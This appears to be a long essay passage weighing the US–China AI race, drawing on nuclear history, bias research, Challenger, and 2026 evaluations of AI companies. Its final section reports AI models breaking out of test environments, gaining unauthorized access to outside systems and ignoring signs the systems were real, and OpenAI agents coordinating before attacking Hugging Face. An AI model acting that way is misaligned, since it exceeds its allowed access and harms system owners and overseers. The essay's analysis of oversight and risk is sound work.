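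None of the experts said what China would do if the United States slowed down. They mostly work on trade and telecoms, and a state newspaper chose them, so their comments are better evidence of the official line than of what China's leaders privately think. But their suspicion has some basis. Amodei's plan did include tighter limits on China, and no leading American company had stopped. An offer that combined a verifiable American slowdown with some easing of chip restrictions would at least have tested whether they objected to the terms or to slowing down itself.

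Meanwhile, the two governments were talking. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' September meeting, though the rest of its headline cautioned against ruling the two men out. After the meeting, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a September Axios story.

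The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

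Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make because neither side wanted to hand control of its missiles to AI. Limiting the training of new models would require major sacrifices from both, and nothing public from Shenzhen suggests that they came close to agreeing on such a limit. The Associated Press, in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), described both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing their own concerns.

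There is little reason to think that China would stop just because the United States had. These statements don't support a 35% or 58% chance of stopping China, which a leader might need before choosing restraint over racing. There is more reason to think that China would slow somewhat, whether it wanted to or not, and that it might bargain. Whether it would overtake the United States depends mostly on how long the Americans waited.

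### The German bomb

Forecasts about a rival are easier to judge once the rival's archives are open. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. The fear was sensible. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had Werner Heisenberg and other first-rate physicists. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about what they might do.

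By the middle of 1942, however, when the Manhattan Project was just getting started, German officials had concluded that a bomb was too distant to affect the war, and they kept only a modest research program. American leaders learned this through the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg in November 1944, captured papers convinced the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. The following April, in a cave at Haigerloch, the team found the Germans' last experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

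The news that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb made little difference to the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after hearing it, but hardly anyone followed him. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had no serious prospect of building one. By then the project had its own staff, a budget of about $2 billion and new purposes.

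The American atomic bomb program helped to create its next rival, the Soviet program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Spies in the Manhattan Project then passed on so much information that the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was essentially a copy of an American one. Chinese developers who distill American AI models, training their own models on the outputs, get similar but less complete help.

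A skeptic about the AI race can conclude from the Manhattan Project that a government may be sincerely and reasonably wrong about a rival, and that its program may continue after it discovers the mistake. The case is much weaker evidence about what Roosevelt should have done. He couldn't have known in 1942 that Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb program, and if the Germans had been close, stopping would have been a disaster. Chinese AI also differs from the German bomb program because outsiders can download and test many Chinese models. A government today is more likely to misjudge a rival's intentions, which such tests can't measure. And building the bomb as insurance against Germany carried little risk of destroying the United States by accident. If AI developers are right about the dangers of their own systems, building AI as insurance against a rival is much less safe.

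### The hydrogen bomb

The decision to build the hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel, because this time the rival was real. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted an all-out program to build the "Super", a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In October the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it.

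All eight members present opposed the crash program. Six thought the United States should never build such a weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop one, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. The six also responded to the argument that the Russians might build the weapon anyway, writing that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them" and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

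President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that lasted only a few minutes. By the usual account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and said that the United States had no choice. This is a short version of the inevitability argument. He didn't ask whether American restraint might affect what the Russians did, or how much it would matter if they finished first.

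The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much less powerful device of a different design in August 1953, and a true counterpart to the American weapon in November 1955.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the nuclear program, would have gone ahead even if the Americans had held back. He thought they already understood what the weapon could do and would have taken an American halt for "a cunning, deceitful maneuver" or for a sign of stupidity or weakness. Sakharov had no direct knowledge of Stalin's thinking, and he was writing decades later. But he had joined the work in 1948, more than a year before Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, so the Soviet effort can't have been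 merely a reaction to that decision.

In *The Advisors* (1976), the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered what would have happened if the United States had taken the committee's advice and started its own program only after seeing the Soviet test of August 1953. He thought it would probably still have had a hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union, or earlier. Even in his worst plausible case, in which the Soviets got there first, the gap would have been short and would have done little harm, because the United States had more than a thousand atomic bombs by 1953. It had also tested a fission bomb in November 1952 that was more powerful than the Soviet device of the following summer.

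York assumed that the Soviets might have taken longer without an American example to spur them and perhaps to study. It now looks doubtful that they had anything to study. Sakharov recalled that his colleagues collected fresh snow in the hope of finding traces of the 1952 American test, but that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. York's main conclusion doesn't depend on this point, because his worst case already assumed that the Soviets would have kept to their actual schedule.

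Sakharov and York can both be right. Even if Stalin was certain to go ahead, the United States might have lost almost nothing by waiting to see whether he did. Officials who quote Sakharov against an AI pause therefore also need to show that China would gain something important in the time it took the United States to notice and start again.

That half of the argument is easier to make for AI than it was for the hydrogen bomb in 1950. York could accept coming second because atomic bombs would deter a Soviet Union that had hydrogen bombs, but supporters of an AI race usually assume that nuclear weapons would not deter a state with superintelligence. The American lead in hydrogen bombs was about three years, compared with months in AI. Nuclear tests also spread radioactive debris around the world, which is how the United States found out about the Soviet atomic bomb in 1949, while a training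 run in a closed data center leaves no such trace.

The hydrogen bomb debate also concerned a weapon that was dangerous mainly if someone decided to use it. Neither Sakharov nor York had to consider a device that might escape its makers' control, so their arguments about Truman's decision can inform only the part of the AI debate about rivals. York's plan treated the first Soviet test as a safe signal to begin. If a rival's first superintelligence went out of control, that signal could itself be the catastrophe, and an American program started then would be useless.

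## Whether one state's restraint changes the rules others follow

An American decision to hold back could influence countries besides China. Other governments and dozens of companies are deciding how much testing to do, which agreements to sign and whose safety methods to copy. Proponents of the inevitability argument assume that American restraint wouldn't change those decisions. Opponents reply that a leading state helps set what others regard as normal, so its choices can change the risk from programs it doesn't run.

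This kind of influence matters most when there are many builders. In the earlier example, a state and five rivals each have an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 47%. If the state adopts a precaution that cuts its own risk to 8%, the total falls by just over one point. If all five rivals copy it, the total falls by seven and a half points in all. A leader's claim that the country is only one builder among many is therefore a reason to care more about the example it sets, provided that others follow examples at all.

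### How restraint could spread

A government considering a safety rule doesn't know in advance how much it will cost, or whether its companies can stay competitive under it. If the United States required months of outside testing and its companies kept their lead, officials elsewhere would learn that their own companies could stay competitive under such a rule too. Companies that opposed it would lose one of their best arguments. But a government that distrusts the United States may see the example as a trick, as Sakharov thought Stalin would have done.

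Restraint can also make a state more credible in negotiations. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers promised in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue disarmament and then kept their arsenals. *Read the deal*, an Associated Press story (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), reports that President Trump explained in September why he hadn't wanted to cooperate much with China on AI: "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to suspect that any later American proposal was meant to protect the lead. But a state that has already given up its program has less to trade in negotiations.

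Safety techniques can spread between rivals that don't trust each other. If American researchers publish a better way to detect deception in a model, a Chinese company can use it at once, and has a commercial reason to, since customers don't want models that deceive them. The United States could pay for such research and publish it whether or not it was racing. The benefit may be smaller if, as in Stafford and colleagues' model, builders respond to better safety by going further.

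The last channel is pressure from markets and allies. Companies that sell in a large market often follow its rules everywhere, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence on privacy and chemical rules. Allies can add to the pressure. In 2023 the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, tightened its export rules after American lobbying. The United States didn't have to give up anything to achieve that. But an allied government would probably find it easier to impose a safety rule on its companies if American companies already followed the same one.

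### Influence from the front

A country that stops may lose much of this influence. Developers copy the methods of whoever has the best models, and researchers can't easily work out how to control systems they don't have. Foreign buyers won't accept American conditions if they can get a better model from China. If the United States stopped and China took the lead, Chinese practice could become the standard. The most advanced models would still be dangerous, and the country most worried about the danger would have little say over them.

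Dario Amodei founded Anthropic on a version of this idea for companies, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He explained in November that he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He argues that Anthropic can thus make the total risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist.

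Amodei admits that although a company in the lead can do more to raise other companies' standards, its lead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. The hiring story is plausible, but it is his own account of how his company does good.

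The six-program example can test whether such a claim is possible. Without the careful builder, five rivals at 10% each produce a total risk of 41.0%. Suppose the careful builder joins them with a risk of 8%, and its example brings each of the others down to 8% as well. The total falls to 39.4%, so its participation makes the world safer. But if its presence at the front speeds up the field enough to add half a percentage point to every program's risk, the total rises to 41.3%, slightly higher than without it. Its participation makes the world safer only if its example reduces risk by more than the acceleration and the additional program increase it. The first-finisher model gives a more favorable result for the careful builder.

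Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices. He thinks the practices at the "top" are still woefully inadequate, which makes this a bad trade, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can have some influence from second place. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice to improve their chances of being hired at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits want.

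A state doesn't need to own the newest model as much as a company does. The United States also has a huge market, a good deal of control over advanced chips, and many allies, and it would keep all of these if its companies slowed down by a few months. Fear of losing influence is therefore a good reason to avoid a long halt that lets China pass, but not to avoid safety rules that leave the United States ahead. A state could also hold on to a lead for the sake of influence and never use that influence. Others are most likely to notice restraint when a state gives up something it clearly could have built.

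### Three times a superpower went first

President Nixon announced on November 25, 1969, that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. He didn't wait for the Soviet Union to promise the same. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, while Moscow wanted it to cover chemical weapons too. Moscow dropped that demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972. More than 180 countries have since joined.

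The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own program. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, as part of an effort that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were hiding their program. The convention provided for no routine inspections, which might have corrected that assumption or exposed the Soviet program.

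Mikhail Gorbachev had less success when he halted Soviet nuclear testing on August 6, 1985. He invited the United States to join him and extended the moratorium several times, but the Reagan administration refused. It said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, and that it couldn't be sure of detecting small Soviet explosions. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, 1987.

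The moratorium did have some effect. In 1986 the Soviet government let a private group of American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main test site, which weakened the argument that nobody could check a ban. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, and the US Congress imposed one on American tests within about a year, but by then the Soviet Union no longer existed.

The quickest response to one state's restraint came in 1991. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty, although American officials later doubted that Russia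 had done everything it promised.

Verification doesn't explain these results. The test moratorium was the easiest of the three to check, because distant instruments can detect most underground explosions, but the United States didn't match it. Gorbachev matched Bush's cuts in a little over a week, although neither side would be inspecting the other. Verification seems to have mattered more afterwards. Without it, the Soviet Union was able to cheat on biological weapons for two decades, and doubts about the 1991 cuts persisted.

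How much each government valued the weapons explains more. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that the United States would be better off if poorer countries didn't want them. Soviet leaders evidently thought biological weapons were worth having. Reagan's officials valued nuclear tests for the new weapons they made possible. By the autumn of 1991, short-range nuclear weapons had become a burden to both sides because the Cold War in Europe was over and the Soviet Union was breaking up. After the failed coup against Gorbachev that August, both governments had reason to fear losing track of warheads in the Soviet republics. Gorbachev probably wanted many of them gone before Bush said anything.

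Three famous cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a state that goes first gets a quick response when its rival already has its own reasons for restraint. Advanced AI currently looks more like nuclear testing in 1985, since Beijing and Washington both want it and neither trusts the other. It would look more like short-range weapons in 1991 if leaders in both capitals came to believe they might lose control of their own most capable systems.

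Nixon's decision also shows that a state can help change the formal rule for most of the world without changing the behavior of the country that matters most. The United States could tolerate being deceived because it still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. If a few advanced programs create nearly all the risk from AI, compliance by one of the countries running them would reduce that risk much more than signatures from 180 others.

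### Evaluators and auditors in 2026

No leading state has given up frontier AI, so the most recent evidence comes from companies. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access. As Amodei described the role, they would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that Sam Altman responded on September 12 by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. This is good evidence of influence, because a direct competitor promised the same measure almost immediately and in reply to Anthropic.

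OpenAI delivered something weaker two months later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, named four outside organizations that would take part in a pilot. One of them sent a team of six for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI limited the team's access but agreed to let the team explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's own alignment tests. Many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

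Mowshowitz thinks so too, though he was glad to see credible evaluators get any access. He noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as keeping its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. That makes it hard to say how much Anthropic's example influenced the pilot.

The accord came on September 29, 17 days after Altman's pledge. President Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of protection that companies should have under the accord: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the whole system. Amodei later wrote that the steps recommended in the accord were similar to his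 own.

Reporters traced the accord to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, although the order of events makes it look as though Anthropic's example had spread to the whole industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, found that the idea was Zuckerberg's and that he began thinking about it at a state dinner for President Xi. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, adds that he had been talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson there and later circulated a draft. Zuckerberg had kept his distance from the calls for a slowdown. His four layers also resemble the internal controls, internal and external auditors and board committee that public companies use to check their accounts, more than they resemble evaluators who work alongside a company's staff.

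AI safety failures could also plausibly have led to both Anthropic's commitment and the accord, even if neither influenced the other. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of such failures. Amodei had cited one of them, the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, as a reason for his proposals.

Anthropic may still have had an indirect effect, though no public evidence settles whether it did. Amodei's essay increased the pressure on other companies to offer something, and an accord that let them police themselves may have appealed to Zuckerberg as an alternative to slowing down. In that case, Anthropic's example would have helped produce a milder substitute for what Amodei wanted.

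On December 3 the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. They will also "aim" to have board committees review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

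The September accord had no timetable. The companies agreed on one after meeting the administration's AI task force, which is better evidence that a government can influence its own companies than that one company can influence the others. This is encouraging for a state that wants several competitors to take the same precaution at once, though Microsoft and Amazon, whose leaders attended the September lunch, didn't sign the accord.

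Even a practice that spreads widely may not do much good. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that evaluators inside companies won't be effective without government enforcement. Amodei compared them to the supervisors inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. Karpf expects private evaluators to earn far less than the people they check and end up applying for jobs at the same companies. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

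All six signatories are American, and Anthropic took its precaution without giving up its place among the leading developers. So the events of 2026 offer some evidence that a safety practice requiring fairly little sacrifice can spread among companies under one government, but no evidence that a rival state would copy a halt requiring a large one. The auditors' terms of access may help show how much Anthropic's example has influenced other companies. The accord doesn't require employee-like access, so if Meta or SpaceX grants it anyway, Anthropic's influence will be a more likely explanation than the accord.

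## Whether builders underestimate their own chance of an accident

An outside auditor is useful mainly because a builder can be wrong about its own system. The calculations above took the state's own risk, p, as given. In practice, that figure comes from people who are building the system or want it built. If they tend to underestimate it, a leader can reason correctly about rivals and still make the wrong decision.

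### The most willing builder

Suppose a system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five developers each estimate that chance. Their estimates are honest and unbiased, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. On average, the lowest of the five falls 1.16 standard deviations below the true figure, at about 9%. The developer with that estimate has the least reason to hesitate. The developer most likely to build the system is therefore one who thinks it much safer than it is, even though none of the five is biased towards optimism.

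Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several agents can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts if it estimates the action's value to be above zero. If each agent has a chance e of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N agents takes it is 1 − (1 − e)^N. Suppose each developer builds whenever it estimates the risk to be below 10%, and a lone developer would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 50% with four developers and 58% with five.

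Everyone in the model wants what is best for all, so greed does not cause the problem. One of the paper's possible examples is Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left Los Alamos. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he began to fear a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British project. Other physicists had made similar discoveries, and any one of them could have revealed the idea.

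A developer can correct for the curse, much as bidders can at an auction. The highest bidder has probably overestimated the value of the prize, so sensible bidders lower their bids. Similarly, a developer who learns that four equally well-informed others all think the system is more dangerous should raise its own estimate of the risk, in this example by nearly six points.

The AI race fits the model only partly. The leading developers are all building already, so the lowest estimate affects their speed and caution more than whether anyone starts. There may also be fewer independent judgments than there are companies. With two developers instead of five, the expected lowest estimate is about 12%. With five developers whose errors have a correlation of one half, perhaps because they read the same research, it is about 11%. Shared errors are not reassuring, though, because everyone may then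 be wrong in the same direction, with nobody disagreeing to give a warning.

Selection can also happen inside a company, when worried researchers leave. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, describes the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google over safety fears in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024. Suppose five of a company's ten senior researchers put the risk at 5% and five put it at 25%, for an average of 15%. If three of those who put it at 25% resign, the average drops to about 11%, though nobody has changed their mind and the system is no safer.

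*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree, admitting that a rule against acting alone might have worked badly in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But they reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. The objection is also about whether to discourage lone action in general. It doesn't make the lowest of five estimates more accurate, and the world could recover from most mavericks' mistakes.

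### Optimism about one's own chances

Individual estimates may also be biased. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones.

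In a second study, students listed what affected their own chances of eight events, and another group read the lists. The readers became less optimistic about themselves, though some of their optimism remained. People apparently think of their own advantages and forget that others have advantages too. An American official who has toured a laboratory in San Francisco but only read intelligence summaries about one in Hangzhou could easily make the same mistake.

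A related error is the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over events. In the best-known experiment, which Ellen Langer published in 1975, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others took the one the seller handed them. When later asked their selling price, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although choosing a ticket does not improve its odds.

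*Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* surveyed about 8,700 people during the pandemic. Respondents were optimistic about their chances of avoiding infection compared with other people's, and less so about avoiding severe illness. They also thought they had more control over infection than over severe illness, but perceived control accounted for only a small part of the difference in optimism.

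Some psychologists doubt that comparative optimism exists. If a disease strikes one person in twenty, most people have a below-average risk, and a questionnaire with few possible answers doesn't let the high-risk minority report how far above average they are. The average answer then looks optimistic even if everybody is right. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, ran five studies that controlled for such artifacts and found no comparative optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones.

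That objection is serious, and it means nobody should use the student surveys to work out a correction for p. It is weaker against studies of conflict, which don't all use the same kind of questionnaire. In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), Kahneman and Renshon argue that nearly all the biases psychologists had uncovered in recent decades favor hawkish decisions. Renshon told Harvard Magazine that leaders are overconfident because they exaggerate their own strengths, overestimate their control over events and have an unrealistic view of the likely outcomes. He and Kahneman pointed to the First World War, when the leaders on every side thought themselves much less hostile than their enemies and expected a quick victory.

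Kahneman and Renshon's chapter also describes a wargame that Johnson, McDermott and colleagues ran in 2006 (Econlib 2015 summarizes the design). Players from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, ranked themselves against the other players before starting. In each of six rounds, they chose whether to negotiate, surrender, threaten, fight or do nothing. They generally expected to do better than they did, and the most confident were the most likely to attack. The experiment links overconfidence to a choice between conflict and restraint, though the players were volunteers competing for small bonuses, not heads of government.

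If hawkish biases affect AI policy, they would distort more than the estimate of p. A president might underestimate the danger in American laboratories and also overestimate the chance that China means to race, and both errors would make racing look better. A hawkish conclusion can still be right. China may be as determined as a biased observer thinks, and only evidence about China can settle that.

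### What managers believed about the space shuttle

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the Challenger disaster of January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers, who approve launches but seldom inspect the engines, put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

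The estimates for the main engines alone varied nearly as much:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The managers' estimate of the chance of an accident was more than 300 times lower than that of the Marshall engineers who reported to them. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to reassure the government to keep their funding, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. In either case, a minister who relied on such an agency would get the wrong number.

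NASA flew the shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia, or about one per 68 flights. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million, whereas the engineers' estimate implied one or two losses.

Managers had also treated successful flights as proof of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case through a third of the radius. A seal in a test had not failed until it was cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all, so the erosion was a warning. The 24 successful flights before Challenger were weak evidence of safety, because even at the loss rate the shuttle turned out to have, it had about a 70% chance of surviving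 them all. Seventeen years later, NASA lost Columbia after managers had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the orbiter.

### Errors that nobody inside could see

In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb that yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about six. They knew that one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would feed the reaction, but they assumed that the more plentiful lithium-7 would do almost nothing. In the explosion, lithium-7 broke apart and fed the reaction too. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that September. Better communication wouldn't have prevented the accident, because the designers themselves were wrong about lithium-7.

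The bomb's designers were among the best physicists in the world, and no manager had lowered their estimate. Other physicists at the same laboratory would probably have made the same mistake. But weapon designers don't always guess low. Five weeks after Bravo, in a test named Koon, a bomb expected to yield one megaton produced about a tenth of that. The designers' errors ran in both directions and were far larger than they had allowed for, but underestimates matter much more when the result can be a catastrophe.

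In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether a disciplined organization with good training and plenty of backup systems could handle nuclear weapons almost without accidents. The American military seemed a favorable case, but he found a series of near misses. These supported the more pessimistic theory of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly.

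One of the near misses happened in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, thinking that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Safety measures could themselves cause an accident. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. It had been circling to watch over a radar station, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. If a bomb had gone off and destroyed the station, they might have mistaken the explosion for an attack.

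The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. It is reasonable to conclude that the safeguards worked, but Sagan argues that the organizations involved learned less from these accidents than they should have, because officers had careers to protect, secrecy kept outsiders from checking, and superiors often heard that the system had performed well. His cases explain how a government could underestimate the risk of accidental war for decades without noticing, though they can't be used to calculate its probability.

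### What AI companies knew in 2026

An AI company today has some of the same reasons to report favorably on itself. It sells its models, needs investors and fears that rivals will use whatever it discloses. Anthropic nevertheless publishes long assessments of its own risks, which makes it the best-documented case. Its reports may therefore make it look worse than companies that publish less.

The assessments became less reassuring over the year. A review of the August edition, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. It became less sure of its "low" rating for the risk from automating AI research because its models had reached the top of the scale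 on its best tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked several of these claims. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, partly because weeks of use had passed without a major incident. That record is useful evidence against frequent failures but, as with the shuttle, weak evidence against rare ones. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for the risk from automated research.

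In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

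The reason for a risk rating matters more to a government than the rating itself. If a system is safe because it is weak, the rating becomes outdated as the system improves, and the purpose of the race is to improve it. A president who read "low" in the summer of 2026 and applied that rating to the next two generations of models would be making an error that METR specifically warned about.

The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and gave the company the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, but the next month it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how fast AI was accelerating the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explained that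 the information could accelerate other developers. That worry is reasonable in a race, which is why a race makes risk estimates harder to check. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

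Models had meanwhile been attacking real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, in that search and found it only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

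In *AISN #79*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write that agents at OpenAI communicated and worked together before the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents too had broken out of an environment that was supposed to be secure.

These incidents show that developers were wrong about whether their test environments were closed, and that one developer took seven months to learn of a break-in by its own model. An official who had asked in June how often such incidents happened would have received a sincere but wrong answer. The incidents don't yield a value for p, however. Nobody was hurt, the tests ran without the usual safeguards, and incidents this serious seem to be rare.

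Anthropic also gave officials a softened account afterwards, writing to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked back the letter and that Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had recklessly pressed on. Congress could eventually read both accounts, whereas the public could not do so for most of Sagan's near misses.

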